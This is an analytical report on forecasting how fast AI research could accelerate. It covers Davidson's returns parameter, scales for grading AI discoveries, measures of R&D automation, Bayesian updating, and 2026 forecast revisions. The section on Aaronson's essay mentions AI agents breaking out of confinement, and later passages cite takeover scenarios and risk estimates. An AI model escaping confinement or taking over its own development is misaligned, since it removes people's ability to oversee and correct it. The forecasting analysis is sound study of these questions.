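Even without a compute bottleneck, progress could slow because good ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency twice, while if r is 0.5, total effort must double twice to double efficiency once.

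If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and computing is not a bottleneck, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates when r is higher and slows when it is lower. For example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last with an r of 2, and twice as long with an r of 0.5. Eth and Davidson thought the available estimates made an r above 1 plausible, but those estimates came from years when the number of chips was growing quickly.

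That growth may have made r look too high, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run but by 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A company that discovers the design and then buys many more chips will credit the design with a gain that was impossible on the old chips.

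Davidson uses another invented example to show how large the error might be. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3 times. But if the company used only 10^25 operations with its 2026 algorithms, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain without extra computing is 2.5 times.

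Because r compares growth rates, the correction multiplies it by ln 2.5 / ln 3.3, or about 0.76. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.1, still above the threshold of 1, while an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which implies that progress fades. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which is too little time for computing to grow much. The companies could measure the correction by training their newest algorithms at last year's scale, which in this example would take a third of the computation they had spent on the new model. Davidson has asked them to publish the results.

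## Criteria for weighing discoveries, and what they imply about takeoff speed

AI companies publish few measurements of their own research, and outsiders can't check most of those. Anyone forecasting takeoff speed therefore also has to use discoveries as evidence and decide how much each one counts. Researchers proposed several sets of criteria in 2026. The proposals conflict over what it means for an AI system to make a discovery by itself, and companies could inflate their results on many of the measures.

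### Grading a single discovery

King has the longest list of criteria, with separate scores for correctness, novelty, significance, autonomy, human help, cost, generality, reproducibility, explanation and safety, among others. To score explanation, he would test whether scientists who have studied the discovery can make predictions or solve problems they couldn't before. In his view, a system that gets the right answer by breaking legal or safety rules has failed.

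An average would not help a laboratory decide which system to buy, because a system that scores 10 for autonomy and 2 for significance has the same average, 6, as one that scores 2 and 10.

Google DeepMind's scale is simpler. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) grades AI mathematics for autonomy and significance. The autonomy grade is H if people did the main work, C if people and AI both made essential contributions, and A if AI produced all the core mathematics. The significance grade runs from 0 to 4. The table shows the grades Google DeepMind gave some of its own results.

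| Level | Meaning | Results by Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for a contest or a student exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a sound research journal | A formula for constants called eigenweights (A) |
| 3 | Major advance, fit for one of the top five general journals | None |
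| 4 | Landmark of importance to a generation | None |

Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians write, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones. Feng and colleagues made it that wide to avoid arguments about how to rank human work. They warn that an A2 grade doesn't mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

When Google researchers published the scale in February 2026, they knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3. Since then, as Braverman mentions, AI has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. That proof also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, so it surely belongs at Level 4 for significance. The scale came first, so Google could not have drawn up the top level to fit the proof.

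Feng and colleagues wanted a scale partly because many people have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies want their systems to look capable, and mathematicians get more publicity if they overstate AI's contribution to their work. Technically correct answers can also mislead. In Google's trial on Erdős problems, experts could clearly mark 200 of the system's answers as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct (31.5%), but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Only 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem, so a company could truthfully announce either percentage.

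### What counts as the AI's own discovery

Google's scale gives an A even when a person posed the question. King would also record who chose the problem, because choosing it is part of the science. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a more demanding case, in which an AI system makes discoveries that it finds interesting. As long as people supervise the work, a sceptic can say that those people made the discovery and used AI as a tool.

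Many results get different grades depending on the definition. OpenAI supplied the problems for its 722 mathematics papers, so even those that needed no further help would get an A under Google's definition but a lower grade under King's. The 3SUM algorithm does well under both, since an Anthropic employee had asked Claude only to check some cryptographic constructions.

Autonomy can also differ from counterfactual value. If a conversation with an AI model leads a mathematician to the key idea, the result gets an H on Google's scale, even if the research might never have happened otherwise. Conversely, AlphaEvolve found an improvement to a chip circuit, but Google's ordinary design software found the same one. A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems can do should look at autonomy, while a funder who wants more discoveries should look at counterfactual value.

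### Measuring the automation of AI research

Other proposals cover a company's whole research effort. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They think existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect other work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. They also doubt that high scores translate directly into productivity, because fitting a new tool into real work takes effort.

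In their view, no single measure is enough, but several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. The table lists six of the 14 and one way each could mislead.

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | A company can train its models for the tasks |
| Trials that compare staff with and without AI | Staff may hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
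| Staff surveys | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on coding may mean more time checking code |
| Number of researchers | A company may cut staff to save money |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital | It rises when a company buys more chips |

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $3 billion on computing, so capital makes up 75% of the total. If it then triples its computing budget to train larger models, capital's share rises to 90%, even though AI has not taken over any of the researchers' work. The increase would be stronger evidence of automation if the researchers also reported spending less time on tasks that agents now do.

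Trials are the hardest of these measures to manipulate if someone other than the company runs them, but they are slow and expensive. Surveys are cheap but easy to slant. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share some sensitive measures only with auditors or governments. That would make companies more willing to report, but the public would have to trust the auditor's summary, as it does with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

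Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could then report success on the same tasks, rather than on whichever ones their researchers happen to give agents. Someone would still have to measure how well AI does each task.

METR's 2025 forecasting study defined faster progress as a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows by a larger factor than it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would then be at least three times as fast. Effective compute measures how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model. It counts extra chips as well as better methods, so a company could meet the definition partly by spending more.

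### Five cases on the same criteria

The next table applies the main criteria to five cases: the faster algorithm for 3SUM, the attack that led to HAWK's withdrawal, the rule that assigns jobs in Google's data centres, the robotic laboratory that made predicted compounds, and the lung drug now in Phase 3.

| | 3SUM bound | HAWK attack | AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | A-Lab | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
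| Correct | Yes, checked by computer | Yes, confirmed by HAWK's designers | Yes, measured in use | Partly disputed | Unclear whether it works |
| New | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a small change | Its team no longer claims so | Yes |
| Significant | Very, to theorists | Yes, to a choice of standard | Slightly, to science | Somewhat, to automated chemistry | Very, if it works |
| Useful at real sizes and costs | No | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not yet known |
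| Adopted | Only in theory | Yes, HAWK withdrawn | Yes, across Google | Not shown | No, still in trials |
| AI's part | Found the algorithm | Found the attack | Wrote the rule | Chose and revised recipes | Chose the target and designed the molecule |
| Human help | Chose the area and later strengthened the bound | Little during the search | Supplied the old rule and the scoring | Built the laboratory and rechecked the results | Ran the trials |
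| Known cost | 16 million tokens | About $100,000 | Engineers' time unknown | 17 days of robot time | Years of trials |

None of the five does well on every criterion. The HAWK attack comes closest, while the 3SUM bound and the scheduling rule have almost opposite strengths. Rentosertib's most important entries are unknown and should stay so until the trial ends, because giving the drug half marks for usefulness would treat missing evidence as a mediocre result. King similarly says that inconclusive experiments should not be forced to count for or against a hypothesis.

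### What AI can do and what AI is changing

A discovery can show what AI systems can do, or that they are changing how fast something happens in the world. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm without help, which is strong evidence of ability, but the algorithm is weak evidence of change because it hasn't made anyone's software faster. The scheduling rule is weak evidence of ability, since AlphaEvolve could test each version in a simulator, but it does have a practical effect. If it gave Google's AI researchers 0.7% more computing power, they would gain at most about two and a half days of progress a year.

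AI systems could be very good at research without causing a fast takeoff. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses an argument by the economist Tom Cunningham that AI systems could do research autonomously and still run into diminishing returns. The situation is like an orchard where robots can pick every apple within two metres of the ground. On the first day they pick far more than people could, but by the second day only the high apples are left, and the owner still needs people with ladders. Adding more robots would not help, and the harvest keeps growing only if the robots learn to climb, which in AI research would mean automating the parts that still need people.

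Counting discoveries over time is a better way to tell whether AI is changing the rate of discovery than looking at a single impressive one. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected all the public data it could find up to August. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but there was no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, such as better solutions to engineering problems. METR calls these observations very loose, and they leave out anything AI companies kept private.

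Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at preprints up to June and found more papers but no sign of more results per paper, measured by figures, tables and theorems. Output per author had risen, mostly because papers had more co-authors. Both studies came out before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so their findings on mathematics are out of date.

### How far one result should move a forecast

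Bayes' theorem gives a way to turn a discovery into a change of opinion. As King explains, an observation supports a hypothesis strongly if it was likely under that hypothesis and unlikely under its rivals. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(result if takeoff is fast) / P(result if takeoff is slow).

Suppose someone initially thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely. If a result had a 0.9 chance of appearing under fast takeoff and 0.6 under slow, the odds become 0.9 to 0.6, and the probability of fast takeoff rises to 60%. If the chances were 0.5 and 0.1, the probability would rise to 83%.

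| Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Probability of fast takeoff if the result appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows that even an impressive result should not change anyone's mind if it was equally likely under either hypothesis. The first row describes a result that most people expected, so we would learn more if it failed to appear than if it appeared.

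Slow takeoff is a single hypothesis in these numbers, but people expect it for different reasons. Some think AI can't do original reasoning, while others think it can but that research will have to wait for computing power. Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a probability of 50% and each kind of slow takeoff 25%. An AI system then finds a galactic algorithm. The chance of this was 50% if takeoff is fast, 10% if AI can't reason originally, and 50% if computing power is the only obstacle.

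The probability that AI can't do original reasoning falls from 25% to about 6%. The probability of fast takeoff rises only from 50% to 62.5%, and that of slow takeoff caused by a shortage of computing rises from 25% to 31%. A galactic algorithm can therefore be excellent evidence of ability but weak evidence about takeoff speed, because it doesn't help settle whether a shortage of computing will slow takeoff.

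Related results also provide less evidence than independent ones. Ten independent results, each with a probability of 0.9 under fast takeoff and 0.6 otherwise, would raise the probability of fast takeoff from 50% to 98%. But ten theorems from one model are mostly evidence of one fact, that the model is good at mathematics. King warns similarly that ten papers on the same dataset are not ten independent confirmations.

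### Why the hypotheses have to come first

The calculation works only if people choose the probabilities before they see the result. Someone who expected slow takeoff might have said in January 2026 that an AI system had a 10% chance of refuting the 3SUM conjecture that year. By November, the same person may feel that the refutation was always likely, since the method dates from 1982 and public models could apply it. Raising the 10% to 50% brings the probability of fast takeoff back down from 83% to 50%, although the evidence has not changed.

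People who expect fast takeoff can make the opposite mistake. They can pick, from hundreds of AI results, the ones their opponents would have thought least likely, and forget the predicted results that never came. A written forecast guards against both errors. For the same reason, King would fix the question, the available information, the system and the human contributions before a test begins.

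Forecasts must also be specific enough to be proven wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true but that detailed ones are still valuable, even when each is unlikely. He co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Because the scenario was specific, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could check it against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July put it nearer 75%.

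Company forecasts are often harder to grade. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but no one could show the prediction to be wrong until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a more precise definition. Its author put the probability at around 6% and wished Anthropic had also predicted earlier steps, so that people could judge the forecast before its deadline.

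Researchers can also test AI by training a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests. This would help measure a model's ability, though King notes that later knowledge can leak into the training data. It wouldn't measure takeoff speed, because AI had no part in the later human discoveries.

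### Have sceptics moved the threshold?

In September, a week after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Scott Aaronson accused AI sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier many computer scientists thought an AI takeover implausible unless certain warning signs came first. They expected to see AI agents break out of confinement and solve Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He writes that both have now happened, yet sceptics answer that the real test is something AI hasn't done yet.

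His remedy is to imagine sending the news back twenty years and asking whether his younger self would have called it the beginning of a singularity, meaning runaway AI progress. He is sure the answer is yes. This is a good rule because it holds people to standards they set before they knew the outcome. It is especially fair to anyone who had said that solving a Millennium problem would change their mind.

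But Aaronson is recalling what people used to say, and few of them wrote down a probability. A threshold can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. In 2006 it was reasonable to assume that a machine that could solve Millennium problems could do almost any intellectual work. By late 2026 AI had solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Someone who learns this can reasonably stop inferring takeoff speed from mathematical ability, as long as they admit they were wrong about the mathematics and say what would now change their mind.

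Aaronson claims that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". That is hard to refute, because any field AI hasn't changed could be one it hasn't reached yet. He also makes claims that can be tested. He doesn't expect to be needed to prove a theorem ever again, and he says AI capabilities are rising dramatically every month. If theorists in 2030 were still regularly solving important problems that AI had failed to solve, or if METR's time horizons stopped growing for a year, that would be strong evidence against his view.

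### If adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, like electricity. On this view, the effects of a new method depend on how fast people and organisations learn to use it. Chan and colleagues cite them on the frictions that can keep a high benchmark score from raising productivity.

Several discoveries in the table fit this view. Rentosertib will need about a decade to reach patients even if it succeeds, and A-Lab's compounds have no reported use. Two cases fit less well, because HAWK's designers acted on the attack almost at once and Chrome plans to reject many certificates within 102 days. People act on a warning faster than they adopt a new product, perhaps because they can respond to a warning just by no longer using something.

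AI companies are the hardest case for this view because they build the tools, employ the people who use them and don't need a regulator's permission to write code with them. If adoption takes weeks inside these companies and decades elsewhere, AI research could speed up greatly while hospitals and factories hardly change. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore weak evidence against fast takeoff, at least in its early stages, because both views predict it.

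A large effect that appeared before organisations had adapted would count against the normal-technology view. Examples would be several companies doubling their research speed in a year because of AI, with little change in staff or computing power, or productivity rising sharply across many industries within two or three years. Supporters of the view could strengthen their position by saying how large and sudden such a change would have to be, because otherwise they could dismiss any fast change as an exception and count any slow one as confirmation.

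### The forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed.

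Less than three months later they changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

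The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, together with its guess that AI now causes about 80% of the increase. On those figures, the rate would have risen from 1 to 1.2 without AI, so AI's speed-up is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his forecast") gives more detail on METR's estimate. The yearly rise in Anthropic's benchmark score went from about 15 points to about 29, a factor of 1.9 (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the ends of that range imply that it sped up research by a factor of 1.08, which is almost no difference, or 2.1.

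The group deserves credit for publishing a probability in August that November's evidence could contradict. But when a careful model gives an event a 4% chance, a report that it has happened could also be mistaken. Suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it were smaller. A forecaster who began at 4% should then be only 18% confident that the speed-up is real. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead, the forecaster should be 63% confident. The case for a large update therefore depends on how reliable METR's estimate is, which outsiders can't judge well because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

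Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Their August model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

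The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods rely on recent data about Anthropic, and an error in those data could move them all in the same direction. The February date also depends on the assumed speed-up of 1.7. It moved later when the group required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other reactions to METR's report. It says that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. If forecasters changed their views because of the report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

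The group's forecast for 2027 will be wrong if the year ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, although it would help to define now how large a slowdown would excuse the miss. An earlier test may be possible. If AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5 times in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. The same growth over the next six months would bring the speed-up to about 3.5 by May 2027, so a new METR estimate still near 1.7 would suggest that the gains were not compounding as a fast takeoff requires.

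A reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists other evidence that would bring the forecasts forward: METR's time horizons growing ever faster, solid studies of how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue from AI coding tools on course to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue would be the hardest of these for a company to inflate, because customers have to keep paying, but it would measure how useful AI is to programmers, not how quickly AI is improving AI.
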